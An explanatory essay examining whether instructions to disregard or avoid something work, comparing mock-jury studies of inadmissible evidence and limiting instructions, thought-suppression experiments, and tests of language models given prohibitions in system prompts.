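# Do instructions to ignore or avoid something work? Evidence from jurors, thought suppression and AI models

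## What it means to ignore or avoid something, and how success is measured

An instruction to ignore or avoid something is meant to keep a fact from influencing a decision, a thought from coming to mind, or a word from being used. Courts rely on such instructions, and companies now write them into the settings of AI chatbots. Researchers have tested them on mock jurors since the 1950s, on volunteers trying to control their thoughts since the 1980s, and more recently on the AI systems behind the chatbots.

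Judges, psychologists and AI developers all give instructions to ignore or avoid something. When a witness accidentally mentions a defendant's old conviction that is inadmissible, meaning the rules of court do not allow the jury to consider it, the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. In a laboratory, a psychologist asks a volunteer to say aloud whatever comes to mind while trying not to think of a white bear. A developer building a shopping assistant with an AI model writes "do not mention competitors" in the assistant's standing instructions.

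These requests differ in what counts as complying. An "instruction to disregard", as Sklansky defines it in the *Stanford Law Review*, tells jurors to ignore particular evidence they have already been exposed to. The judge's instruction concerns the weight jurors give that evidence, so a juror can keep thinking about the old conviction and still comply if the verdict is the same as it would have been without it. The white bear request concerns the thought itself. Psychologists call the attempt thought suppression, and a volunteer who pictures the bear has failed even if they don't mention it. The developer's line is an instruction to avoid, or a prohibition, which forbids saying a named thing or, where an AI system can act, doing it. The assistant has complied if its replies don't mention a competitor, whatever happened inside the model.

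A person can therefore succeed at one of these and fail at another, and there is some evidence that the underlying abilities differ. In *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, Friedman and Miyake (2004) gave 220 adults several tasks that required withholding an automatic response and several that required keeping earlier material from interfering with later material. How well people withheld responses was unrelated to how well they resisted interference from earlier material. Their reports of unwanted intrusive thoughts were related to the second ability but not the first. These were laboratory tasks, not court trials, but the results count against the idea that people use a single ability for all kinds of inhibition.

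A similar split is possible in an AI model. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model might never use the word but still fill the description with cutting boards and chopping. That would meet the developer's standard but not the judge's, under which the idea should carry no weight at all.

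### Three conditions and four outcomes

Suppose that half of the jurors who heard about the old conviction, and then heard the judge's instruction, vote guilty. On its own this figure is useless. Perhaps half would have voted guilty anyway, or perhaps everyone would have done so but for the instruction. A fair test needs three groups of people who judge the same case under different conditions:

- **N**: the information never appears.
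- **M**: the information appears, with no instruction about it.
- **I**: the information appears, with the instruction to disregard it.

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, write that judges generally expect jurors to behave as if they had never heard the evidence. In these terms, judges expect I to equal N. How close the jurors come can be expressed as a fraction:

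share removed = (M − I) / (M − N)

The denominator is the influence of the information when nobody objects to it. The numerator is the part of that influence that the instruction took away. Take invented conviction rates of 40% when jurors never hear about the old conviction (N) and 60% when they hear about it without objection (M), so that the evidence is worth 20 percentage points. The result then depends on the conviction rate among the jurors who received the instruction:

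| Outcome | Conviction rate with instruction (I) | Calculation | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 40% | (60 − 40) / 20 | 1 |
| Partial compliance | 50% | (60 − 50) / 20 | 0.5 |
| No effect | 60% | (60 − 60) / 20 | 0 |
| Backfire | 66% | (60 − 66) / 20 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 36% | (60 − 36) / 20 | 1.2 |

The four most important outcomes are full compliance, partial compliance, no effect and backfire. Another possibility is overcorrection, in which jurors lean so far away from the forbidden evidence that the defendant does better than if it had never come up. Something similar happened in three experiments in *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence* (Schul and Goren, 1997), where mock jurors gave lower judgments of guilt when they had to ignore a strong testimony than when they had to ignore a weak one. The experiments compared strong testimony with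 weak testimony rather than with no testimony, so they show that people adjust more for strong evidence, but not that the share removed went above 1.

The fraction is an average, so a share of 0.5 could mean that every juror discounted half of the evidence, or that half of the jurors discounted all of it and the rest ignored the judge. A low share also doesn't show whether jurors were unable or unwilling to disregard the evidence. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that unwillingness is the usual reason.

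A more serious weakness is that the formula divides by the difference between M and N, so when the two are close, a few votes can change the result greatly. Sandberg and colleagues ran all three conditions with online participants who read about a fatal shooting in a bar, where the inadmissible evidence was a prior conviction. The conviction rate was 43.5% among those who never read about the prior conviction, 44.7% among those who read about it without objection, and 46.5% among those who also read the judge's instruction. These differences were not statistically significant, and the evidence had raised the conviction rate by little more than one percentage point, or about two votes in a group of 152. Yet the vote counts give a share removed of about −1.4, which suggests a large backfire. If two people in the no-objection group had voted "not guilty" instead of "guilty", the share removed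 would have been roughly +53. The measure is therefore only worth computing when the information clearly influenced people.

Leaving out a condition also makes results harder to interpret. Suppose a study with only N and I finds conviction rates of 40% and 50%. Those two rates don't show whether the instruction helped. If M would have been 60%, the instruction removed half of the influence; if M would have been 50%, it did nothing; and if M would have been 45%, it made matters worse. A study with only M and I can show that an instruction helped, but not how much of the influence survived.

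### Language models, tokens and prompts

The AI systems discussed here are language models, computer programs that take in text and estimate what comes next. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of existing writing. They then train it further so that its continuations read as useful replies.

The model works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually favouring the likely ones, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

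The text given to an AI model is called the prompt. In a commercial product, it normally consists of a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which the user may never see, followed by the user's messages. System prompts often contain prohibitions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an airline that instructs its customer service assistant, "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." Anthropic says the likely purpose is to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays.

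The model turns a prompt into probabilities by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can partly tell from the activations which concepts the model is representing at a given moment. Every token of the prompt feeds into the calculation, including the name of whatever the prompt forbids.

*Semantic Gravity Wells*, a 2026 paper on forbidden words, illustrates the difficulty with the question "What is the capital of France?", which the model has to answer without saying "Paris". The paper calls the pull towards the forbidden word semantic pressure, which one can measure as the probability that the model would produce the word if nothing forbade it. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is 90% without the ban and 20% with it. The ban would then greatly reduce the use of the word, but the model would still say "Paris" in one answer out of five.

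Avoiding a word is harder in longer replies because the ban has to hold at every step. If a forbidden word had a 1% chance of appearing at each of 200 steps, and the steps were independent, it would appear at least once in about 87% of replies. This is only a rough guide, since real probabilities vary from step to step, but it shows why an instruction can make a word much less likely at each step without keeping it out of the reply.

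*Don't Say It!* (2026), an experiment in which language models play the party game Taboo, compares three ways to stop a model from using forbidden words: listing the words in the prompt, blocking the corresponding tokens during generation, and altering the model's activations to weaken the forbidden concepts. Only the first is comparable to instructing jurors, because the other two do not rely on the model following an instruction.

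### Choosing the comparison for a prohibition

By the time the judge speaks, the jurors have already heard about the old conviction, so the judge can only choose between M and I. The developer of the shopping assistant has not yet mentioned competitors, and very often the prohibition is what puts them into the prompt. Since the developer could leave that line out, the choice is between I and N, a prompt that never names the forbidden thing.

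An instruction to disregard backfires if I is higher than M, while a prohibition backfires if I is higher than N. Full compliance with a prohibition means that the forbidden thing never appears, not just that it appears no more often than usual, so the share removed becomes (N − I) / N.

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of baseline on models that are now old. In conversations that tended to lead towards a particular topic, it compared replies under a system prompt that did not mention the topic with replies under one that forbade it. GPT-4 brought up the topic in 33% of cases without the ban and 13% with it, so the share removed was about 0.6. For OpenHermes-7B, a much smaller model, the rate rose from 33% to 36%, a share removed of about −0.1. A different baseline could have hidden this mild backfire. If the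 ban had been compared only with a prompt that named the topic without forbidding it, and that prompt had produced mentions in, say, 50% of replies, then 36% would have looked like a success.

An experiment by Ramnauth and Scassellati shows how much the verdict can vary with real data. They gave the model Llama-3.1-8B a neutral request, such as describing an arctic environment, and varied the text that followed. They scored how close each reply was in meaning to a target concept. When the added text told the model not to mention the concept, as in "Do not mention white bear", the average score across all concepts was 0.284.

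| What followed the neutral request | Average similarity to the concept | How the ban (0.284) looks beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.275 | Slight backfire |
| A request to include the concept | 0.395 | Large success |
| A ban on something unrelated, such as flowers | 0.299 | Slight success |

The large success is the least informative of the three results because it compares a model told to leave the bear out with one told to include it. For a developer deciding whether to add the line, the comparison with the bare request matters most, and there the ban made things very slightly worse. The comparison with the unrelated ban tests only whether naming this concept has an effect that any prohibition would not. The researchers removed replies that named the forbidden concept from the results for the ban, but not from those for the bare request. This should have made the ban look better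 than it was, so the filtering doesn't explain the slight backfire, though it might explain the slight success against the unrelated ban.

Research on thought suppression has a similar problem. In the white bear experiment, reported in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), the comparison group was told to think about the bear. *Ironic effects of thought suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2019) likewise defines the ironic effect as having the thought more than people who deliberately concentrate on it. This test is demanding because someone could think of white bears far more often than a person who had never heard them mentioned and still show no ironic effect.

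Finally, the result depends on what the experimenter counts. Verdicts and exact words are easy to record, but some prohibitions are vaguer. One system prompt in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), written for an assistant that analyses startups, forbids "broad or non-specific information", and two readers could easily disagree about whether a reply breaks that rule. Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each reply mentioned the forbidden topic, directly or indirectly. They then checked 200 of its judgments against those of two human readers, who agreed with it 98.5% and 94.5% of the time. Indirect mentions matter because a search for the name alone would miss them, for example when a shoe shop's assistant is told not to mention Adidas and recommends "the German brand with the three stripes".

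## Jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence

Courts exclude evidence for several reasons, and the reason affects how hard the evidence is to ignore. *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) summarises the American rules, which require evidence to be relevant, reliable and lawfully obtained. Hearsay, a witness's report of what someone else said outside court, usually fails on reliability. A defendant's old convictions may be reliably recorded, but American judges normally exclude them because jurors might convict him for his past and not for the crime on trial. German prosecutors, by contrast, routinely read the defendant's record aloud. If police tap a phone without a judge's permission, the recording is inadmissible even when the defendant confesses on it. A juror who hears that confession has to ignore evidence that is probably true and bears directly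 on guilt.

Other rules have little to do with accuracy. In Sklansky's example, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove fault, because people might otherwise hesitate to fix a hazard.

Judges apply most of these rules by ruling on evidence before the jury hears it, but some inadmissible evidence still gets through. A witness mentions an earlier arrest or a lie detector test, a lawyer lets slip that the defendant is insured, or jurors have read about the case in a newspaper. *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* (Tanford, 1990) cites a Texas case in which the victim's mother cried out from the public seats that the defendant should burn in hell. Normally the opposing lawyer objects, and if the judge agrees, the judge tells the jurors to disregard what they heard. The judge could instead declare a mistrial, but courts rarely do this because it means starting again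 with a new jury.

Appeals courts usually assume that telling jurors to disregard evidence works. Sandberg and colleagues list six states whose courts turned down appeals on this basis in 2023 alone. They also describe a case in which a court assumed nearly the opposite. A Michigan court had sentenced John Antonio Poole to life in prison at eighteen, and he complained on appeal that his lawyer never objected to a hearsay statement by his uncle. The appeals court rejected the complaint, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

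### How mock-jury experiments work

Researchers can't run a real trial twice, once with the disputed evidence and once without it, so they recruit mock jurors, often college students, who read, hear or watch a fictional trial and then vote. Different groups get different versions. The researchers often adjust the case beforehand until votes split about evenly without the disputed evidence. With votes that close, the evidence can probably change verdicts more easily than it could in a real trial where the other evidence is overwhelming.

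Lawyers tend to object that the participants are students, not jurors, and that their verdicts don't send anyone to prison. Sklansky is less concerned about this, because comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. He is more concerned that in most of the experiments people vote alone, without discussing the case as a jury would.

Studies that leave out deliberation may still answer many questions about juries, because individual votes before discussion predict most verdicts. Broeder (1959), in *The University of Chicago Jury Project*, described interviews with more than 1,500 jurors from 213 criminal cases. When the first ballot was split, the initial majority won about 90% of the time. Deliberation could matter more for instructions to disregard, because jurors who have to argue aloud can't easily rely on evidence the judge has ruled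 out. In some recorded mock deliberations, jurors reminded one another to set such evidence aside.

A 1994 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer, which Sklansky summarises, compared jurors who deliberated with jurors who did not. The judge ruled some police testimony inadmissible and told jurors to disregard it. The instruction appeared wholly effective among those who deliberated and only partly effective among the others. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts but not their private beliefs about the defendant's guilt. That still counts as compliance, but an experimenter who asks "Do you think he did it?" instead of "How do you vote?" will underestimate the instruction's effect.

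Some experiments also used instructions that few people could be expected to follow. In 1977 Wolf and Montgomery had a judge exclude a police officer's account of a stakeout on the ground that it "did not legally extend to" what he had observed about the defendant, and the instruction backfired. Sklansky argues, reasonably, that we can learn little from this about how jurors respond to a ruling that makes sense, though he concedes that real judges sometimes give baffling instructions too.

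### The Chicago insurance experiment

The best-known example of an instruction to disregard evidence backfiring comes from the University of Chicago Jury Project, which began in the 1950s with money from the Ford Foundation. Its experiments were unusually realistic. Researchers played people on jury duty a recorded trial based on a real one, let them deliberate as a jury and, with their consent, recorded the discussion.

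In the first of these trials a forty-year-old stenographer was suing a driver whose car had hit the one in which she was a passenger. American courts do not let jurors treat a defendant's liability insurance as a sign that he was careless, and lawyers have long suspected that jurors award more when they think an insurer will pay. Broeder reported the average awards for three versions of the trial:

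| What the jurors heard | Average award |
|---|---|
| The driver reveals that he has no insurance; nobody objects | $33,000 |
| The driver reveals that he is insured; nobody objects | $37,000 |
| The driver reveals that he is insured; his lawyer objects and the judge tells the jury to disregard it | $46,000 |

If the first row is N, the share removed is (37 − 46) / (37 − 33), or −2.25. Insurance added $4,000 to the award, and the instruction came with a further $9,000 instead of cancelling that increase. The $9,000 is more than the $7,000 gap between the versions in which the driver was clearly at fault and those in which his fault was somewhat doubtful.

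The first row is not really N, though. Tanford describes these jurors as having had no evidence of insurance, but according to Broeder they heard the driver say that he had none. Jurors may award less when they think the driver would have to pay the damages himself, so jurors who heard nothing about insurance might have awarded more than $33,000. If their average had been $35,000, the share removed would be −4.5. Comparing the second and third rows is safer because it doesn't depend on N, and it too suggests that the instruction backfired.

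That comparison comes from an experiment with only thirty juries, spread over three insurance versions, two levels of fault and two voting rules. If the researchers divided the juries evenly, each average in the table rests on about ten of them, and two juries that each awarded $45,000 more than they otherwise would have could produce the entire $9,000 difference. Broeder gave no measure of how widely the awards varied and no significance test. He called the findings tentative and warned that he had probably made some errors in reporting the work, since most of it was other people's. Harry Kalven, the law professor in charge of the project, had published results from the same experiment in 1958, so the two reports don't count as separate evidence.

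The third version also added both an objection and an instruction. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, a paper on courtroom objections, points out that an objection can show jurors that a lawyer is worried about the testimony, which makes it seem more important. The Chicago jurors may have been reacting to the objection. Broeder blamed the "fuss" as a whole.

The recordings show that the instruction did stop jurors from talking about insurance while they deliberated. If the researchers had counted mentions of insurance instead of comparing damages, they would have reported that the instruction worked.

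### Wiretaps and prior convictions

Illegal recordings are a harder test because they can be so incriminating. In 1973, Sue, Smith and Caldwell gave mock jurors a case that included an inadmissible wiretap. The participants decided individually, without deliberating. According to Sklansky's summary, telling them to disregard the wiretap did not eliminate its effect. This result rules out full compliance but is compatible with any of the other three outcomes. A later, unpublished study failed to reproduce the result.

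Engel and colleagues have since run a larger experiment that measured how much an instruction to disregard evidence reduced its influence. They recruited 1,432 Americans online for a series of studies about one case. Each participant listened to about five minutes of evidence in the case against Jason Wells, an employee accused of taking $5,200 from his employer's safe. The researchers made the case deliberately ambiguous, with six items of evidence on each side. In some versions, participants also learned that Wells had admitted the theft on an unauthorised wiretap. The percentages below are calculated from the odds the researchers report.

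| Condition | Share voting guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap (N) | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction (M) | 94% |
| Wiretap, and the judge tells jurors to disregard it (I) | 82% |

The wiretap raised the conviction rate by 38 percentage points, and the instruction to disregard it lowered the rate by 12, removing about 30% of the effect. Both the reduction and the remaining 26-point gap with people who never heard the recording were statistically significant. The recording still had a clear effect after each of three more elaborate interventions, which included appeals to fairness and a small payment.

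The instruction cut the odds of a guilty vote by 71% (an odds ratio of 0.29), from 16:1 to nearly 5:1. A guilty vote was still much more likely than not, but someone who read only the odds ratio could easily think the instruction had removed most of the problem.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The three groups took part in different waves of data collection, and the researchers recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans for the two wiretap groups but not for the first group. These differences are unlikely to explain a jump of 38 points. The participants also voted alone, and a real jury might do better than 0.3, because in a 1983 wiretap experiment by Carretta and Moreland, the instruction reduced jurors' use of the recording especially after they had deliberated. The seriousness of the charge may matter too. Rind and colleagues reported in 1995 that mock jurors followed an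 instruction to disregard a wiretap only when the charge was serious. Engel and colleagues tested their instructions only on the theft, not on a version of the case that added arson.

They got a very different result with prior convictions. They had planned to study ways of reducing the bias that a criminal record causes, but they couldn't find the bias. They tried having a co-worker mention a past conviction, then having a police officer mention it, and then describing an earlier theft at the same workplace. None of these made participants significantly more likely to convict. The prior conviction in Sandberg and colleagues' bar-shooting case had no detectable effect either. Neither result shows that the instruction failed, because there was no detectable bias for it to remove.

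The evidence is mixed. A 1973 study at the London School of Economics found that mock jurors convicted more often after hearing of a previous conviction for a similar offence, but that an instruction to disregard it removed the whole effect in both a rape case and a theft case. Sklansky shows that later authors have repeatedly misreported this study. Some wrote that the instruction worked in only one of the two cases, and others that it had no effect.

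### Combining the experiments

Because the results are so mixed, it is easy to pick an experiment that suits one's argument. This is harder with a meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and concluded that an instruction to ignore the evidence "does not effectively eliminate" its impact.

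This conclusion is about the gap between I and N. On average, jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction still voted differently from jurors who never heard the evidence, so the instructed jurors did not fully comply. Whether the instruction helped is a separate question that depends on M.

Readers have drawn different conclusions from the meta-analysis. A Temple Law article, *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, quotes it to support a legal brief's argument that an instruction could not cure the harm from improper police opinions in a recorded interrogation. The quoted passage, however, describes the effect that remained after the instruction as "small", though "quite robust". Sklansky interprets the same results to mean that instructions reduced the influence of the evidence but did not eliminate it. He adds that the researchers had expected instructions to be ineffective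 and even counterproductive.

Sklansky's reading seems better, but a small remaining effect does not by itself show what share of the evidence's original effect the instruction removed. The general conclusion is therefore about as precise as it can be when it says "reduced but not eliminated", and it would be a mistake to apply the 0.3 from the wiretap experiment to the whole literature.

Steblay and colleagues also looked at what happens when a lawyer objects to evidence and the judge admits it. The dispute accentuated the evidence, which then had a significant impact on verdicts. This could distort experiments that compare "objection overruled" with "objection sustained, please disregard". If the objection makes the admitted evidence more influential, the instruction to disregard will look more effective than it would in comparison with a trial in which nobody had objected.

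Several circumstances went with better or worse compliance:

- When the evidence favoured the prosecution, more of its influence survived if the judge gave no reason for excluding it, or explained that it had been illegally obtained.
- Less survived if the judge said that the evidence was unreliable, was hearsay or had no bearing on the case.
- Less also survived if the judge's closing instructions reminded jurors to disregard anything ruled inadmissible.
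- Deliberation seemed to help, but only four tests measured verdicts after it.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing separate studies, and studies that differ in the judge's explanation usually differ in other ways too. Hearsay is often weaker evidence than a recorded confession, for instance, so jurors might find it easier to ignore no matter what the judge tells them. Experiments that vary only the judge's reason, such as the one by Kassin and Sommers, are a better guide and belong in the discussion of remedies.

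The meta-analysis found that inadmissible evidence still influenced jurors after they were told to disregard it, whether it helped the defence or the prosecution. In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), however, the direction of the evidence mattered. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial of a man accused of robbing a liquor store and murdering its owner, then deliberated in groups of six. They disregarded inadmissible evidence that pointed to guilt, but inadmissible evidence that pointed to innocence still made them less likely to convict. Perhaps jurors are unwilling, more than unable, to ignore evidence that could spare an innocent man.

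Individual studies can also differ widely from the average. Sklansky lists 33 published mock-jury studies, of which 22 concern instructions to disregard evidence and most of the rest concern instructions to use it only for a limited purpose. Going by his one-line summaries, jurors simply followed the instruction in about four of the 22, while in about four others, including the Chicago experiment, it had something like a backfire effect. In most of the remaining studies, jurors complied partly or only under certain conditions. Hardly any specific result has been replicated, partly because psychologists seldom repeat one another's designs exactly.

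Publication bias could also have distorted the findings. Sklansky suspects that it makes the instructions look less effective than they are, because psychologists in this field like to show that the law misunderstands human nature, and a jury that ignores the judge makes a better story than one that obeys. This is plausible, but he has no direct measure of it. Steblay and colleagues calculated that it would take many unpublished null results to make their effects disappear. That suggests the effects are real, but publication bias could still have inflated them.

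### What real juries say about insurance

Researchers can compare some of this with real cases because the Arizona Supreme Court let Shari Diamond and her colleagues film civil juries as they deliberated, on condition that only the researchers would see the tapes. The jurors knew about the cameras, and the American Bar Foundation (2007) reported that 95% of them agreed to take part. Diamond, Murphy and Rose analysed recordings from fifty trials in 2012.

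*Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (Vidmar and Diamond, 2001) also covers insurance, among other subjects. Some of the juries had received instructions to disregard insurance or limit their use of it, and according to Sklansky these instructions appeared only partly effective. Jurors also often speculated about insurance in trials where nobody had mentioned it.

This second observation suggests that a clean N condition is hard to create, because jurors know that drivers usually carry insurance and a judge can't keep that knowledge out of the courtroom. The $33,000 in the Chicago experiment also looks even less like a neutral baseline, because a driver who says he is uninsured corrects an assumption that jurors might otherwise have made.

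The Arizona tapes cannot show what share of the influence of inadmissible evidence the instructions removed, because trials were not randomly assigned to have an instruction or not. What jurors discuss can also understate or overstate what influences them. The Chicago jurors kept quiet about insurance but awarded more, while an Arizona juror might mention it and be told by another that it was none of their business. The cameras may also have affected how jurors behaved. Hastie and colleagues, whose mock jurors seemed to follow instructions to disregard evidence in a 1983 study, cautioned that juries might be "abnormally well-behaved" while social scientists are watching.

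The research on jurors most often shows partial compliance. That is the most natural reading of the meta-analysis, and it matches both the wiretap experiment's results when all three conditions were available and the impression from the Arizona jury rooms. Jurors sometimes comply fully, which seems more likely when they deliberate and when the judge's reason makes sense to them. The instruction can also backfire, but it usually doesn't, and the most famous example of backfire comes from a comparison of about ten juries that got the instruction with ten that didn't.

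## Jurors told to use evidence for one purpose only

Some evidence is admissible for one purpose and inadmissible for another, so a judge can't simply tell jurors to disregard it. Colb points out in *Multi-Relevant Evidence in Criminal Cases* that most American rules of evidence forbid a particular inference, not the evidence itself. A judge who admits such evidence can give a limiting instruction, which tells jurors they may draw one conclusion from it but not another, or use it against one defendant but not another.

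In US federal courts, Rule 105 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to give this limiting instruction if one side asks for it. The committee behind the rules doubted that the instruction would always be enough. Eichhorn (1989), in *Social Science Findings and the Jury's Ability to Disregard Evidence*, notes that the committee wanted judges to consider how well the instruction would work when deciding whether to exclude evidence altogether. Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

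Colb's example is a man on trial for robbery who has an earlier conviction for grand larceny, the theft of valuable property. If he testifies, the prosecutor may bring up the conviction to suggest that he is not a truthful witness. Jurors are allowed to think, "He has a conviction for theft, so I don't trust his alibi," but not, "He has stolen before, so he probably did it this time." Both thoughts start from the same fact and lead towards the same verdict. Jurors have to consider the conviction when weighing the man's testimony and set it aside when weighing everything else, whereas jurors told to disregard it could try to leave it out entirely.

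Under a limiting instruction, jurors can comply fully and still convict more often than jurors who never heard the evidence, because it may give them good reason to trust the defendant less. Suppose that 40% would convict without hearing about the larceny conviction and 50% convict after hearing about it with the instruction. The jurors complied fully if distrust of his testimony explains the whole increase, but if it explains only two of the ten points, most of the increase comes from the forbidden inference. Experimenters can't tell the two inferences apart simply by comparing verdicts, so they need another method.

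### What judges have assumed about jurors

The most quoted criticism of limiting instructions comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York. In *Nash v. United States* (Hand, 1932), a bribery case, the trial judge had admitted a written statement against only one defendant, Keane. Hand wrote that the instruction asked jurors for "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else." He upheld the convictions anyway. He thought the defendants were plainly guilty and that the practice probably helped the search for truth more than it hindered it. He seems to have tolerated the instruction partly because he expected jurors to ignore it and thought this did little harm.

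Hand returned to the problem in *United States v. Delli Paoli* (1956), where a jury had convicted five men over sales of illegal alcohol. One of the five, a buyer named James Whitley, had signed a confession that identified Orlando Delli Paoli as a supplier. The trial judge told jurors to ignore the confession when deciding about the other four. Hand found it very hard to believe that a jury would or could do this and called the instruction a "placebo", but he upheld the conviction. Delli Paoli's lawyer had asked the trial judge to delete his client's name from the confession. Hand thought this would have been useless, because the other evidence made it obvious whose name was missing and the gap would have drawn attention to it.

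Harold Medina, one of the other two judges in the case, believed that jurors generally follow such instructions. He suggested that appeals judges might underestimate juries because they review convictions but not acquittals. The third judge, Jerome Frank, accepted Hand's view of jurors but thought Delli Paoli should get a new trial without the confession. He reasoned that if the instruction almost certainly had no effect, the jury had in practice used the confession against Delli Paoli. Frank's position is more consistent than Hand's, but it would have meant more separate trials.

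The Supreme Court affirmed Delli Paoli's conviction in 1957 but overruled that decision in *Bruton v. United States* (1968). As Justice Thomas recounts in *Samia v. United States* (2023), a man named Evans had confessed that he and George Bruton committed an armed postal robbery. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer couldn't cross-examine him, although the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The court accepted that jurors can often follow an instruction to set information aside, but decided that when a co-defendant's confession named the accused, the risk of failure was too great and the consequences too serious. Sklansky notes that two dissenting justices thought jurors could understand that a suspect's claims about his accomplice are less reliable than his admissions about himself.

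In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the court declined to extend this exception. The prosecution had removed every reference to Clarissa Marsh from a co-defendant's confession, which described a conversation in a car about killing the victims. The confession incriminated Marsh only when she later testified that she had been in the car. The court assumed that jurors would find this inference easier to set aside than a direct accusation, and that an instruction might even stop them from drawing it. It also conceded that courts presume jurors follow instructions more out of practical need than out of certainty that they do.

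The prosecution in *Samia* used a subtler substitution. Carl Stillwell had told federal agents that he was driving a van when Adam Samia shot a woman inside it. At their joint trial, an agent repeated the confession but called Samia "the other person", and the judge told jurors to consider it only against Stillwell. The jury convicted both men, and the Supreme Court upheld Samia's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Thomas argued that courts already rely on jurors to follow limiting instructions about more damaging evidence, such as a defendant's own statements, and that jurors might be suspicious of a man who blames his accomplice. He added that separate trials would be costly and would favor whoever was tried last.

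Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the jury would have known at once who "the other person" was. There were only three defendants, and the prosecutor had described each one's role in the opening statement. Hand had made a similar point about blacking out Delli Paoli's name. Thomas's opinion relies on historical practice and earlier rulings, not on research into how jurors behave, so it doesn't show whether Samia's jurors followed the instruction.

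### Experiments with prior convictions

In a 1968 survey cited by Wissler and Saks (1985) in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, 98% of lawyers and 43% of judges said that jurors can't limit their use of a prior conviction to judging whether a defendant is truthful.

Wissler and Saks tested whether people could use a defendant's criminal record only to judge his honesty. They approached 160 adults in places such as laundromats, supermarkets and airports around Boston and gave each a two-page summary of either a car theft case or a murder case. Some summaries did not mention a criminal record. In the others, the defendant had a conviction for the same crime, for a different crime (murder in the car theft case and car theft in the murder case), or for perjury (lying under oath). Everyone who read about a conviction also read an instruction to use it only to judge whether he was telling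 the truth. If people had followed the instruction, a perjury conviction should have hurt the defendant most, because it is the most relevant to his honesty.

| Prior conviction | Guilty, car theft case | Guilty, murder case | Guilty, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 35% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Same crime | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Different crime | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 70% | 50% | 60% |

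People seem to have used the defendant's record to decide whether he had committed the crime, which they had been told not to do. A conviction for the same crime hurt him most, as one would expect if they were using it this way. Their ratings of his credibility did not differ significantly between the versions, and his record still affected verdicts after Wissler and Saks adjusted for those ratings.

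The results are less consistent than the combined figures suggest. Each group in each case had only twenty people, so one person's verdict changes a group's conviction rate by five percentage points. In the murder case, the three groups who read about a previous conviction were, on average, hardly more likely to convict than the group who didn't, and the group who read about a car theft conviction gave fewer guilty verdicts. In the car theft case, the defendant's average credibility was 4.45 out of 10 without a record and between 3.2 and 3.4 with one. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups of twenty. Some of the extra guilty verdicts may therefore have come from the permitted inference about credibility, though the adjustment for credibility makes it unlikely that all of them did.

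More importantly, the experiment lacked condition M, because everyone who read about a conviction also read the instruction. The results therefore suggest that participants didn't fully follow the instruction, but don't show whether it reduced the conviction's influence, left it unchanged or increased it.

According to Wissler and Saks, an earlier Canadian experiment by Doob and Kirshenbaum (1972) found that people who knew about a prior conviction were equally likely to think the defendant guilty with or without the limiting instruction. Hans and Doob then recorded four-person mock juries, all of which had received the instruction. Juries that knew about a conviction spent no more time discussing the defendant's credibility than juries that didn't, and they sometimes treated the record as a sign of guilt. They also considered the rest of the evidence against him stronger, an influence that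 jurors would find hard to notice, let alone remove.

Prosecutors can also sometimes introduce a similar earlier crime to help prove who committed the present one, as long as jurors don't treat it as evidence of bad character. In a more recent experiment, *Convictions Based on Character*, Cicchini and White (2018) gave 249 mock jurors the same case summary with different evidence about identity. One group read that both sides agreed the defendant was the person who committed the crime, if there had been one. The other group read that he had a somewhat similar prior conviction, along with an instruction not to use it as evidence of his character.

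The conviction could not prove identity better than an agreement that settled the question, so people who used the conviction only to decide identity should have voted guilty no more often than the first group. But 48.0% of the people who learned of the conviction voted guilty, compared with 33.1% of the first group, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the conviction affected more than their judgment of identity. Cicchini and White conclude that cautionary instructions are not effective, but their design cannot show this, because they too had no group that learned of the conviction without the instruction.

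### Confessions and multiple charges

We can learn much less from the experiments about the problem in *Bruton* and *Samia*. To judge from Sklansky's summaries, none of the 33 mock-jury studies he lists tested an instruction to use a confession against one defendant but not another. He writes that we are hardly better placed than the court was in 1968 to say which side of the *Bruton* dispute was right about jurors. The closest study on his list is a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sukel, in which mock jurors failed to follow an instruction to disregard an inadmissible confession. That result suggests confessions are hard to set aside, but jurors might be more suspicious of an accusation by someone trying to shift the blame.

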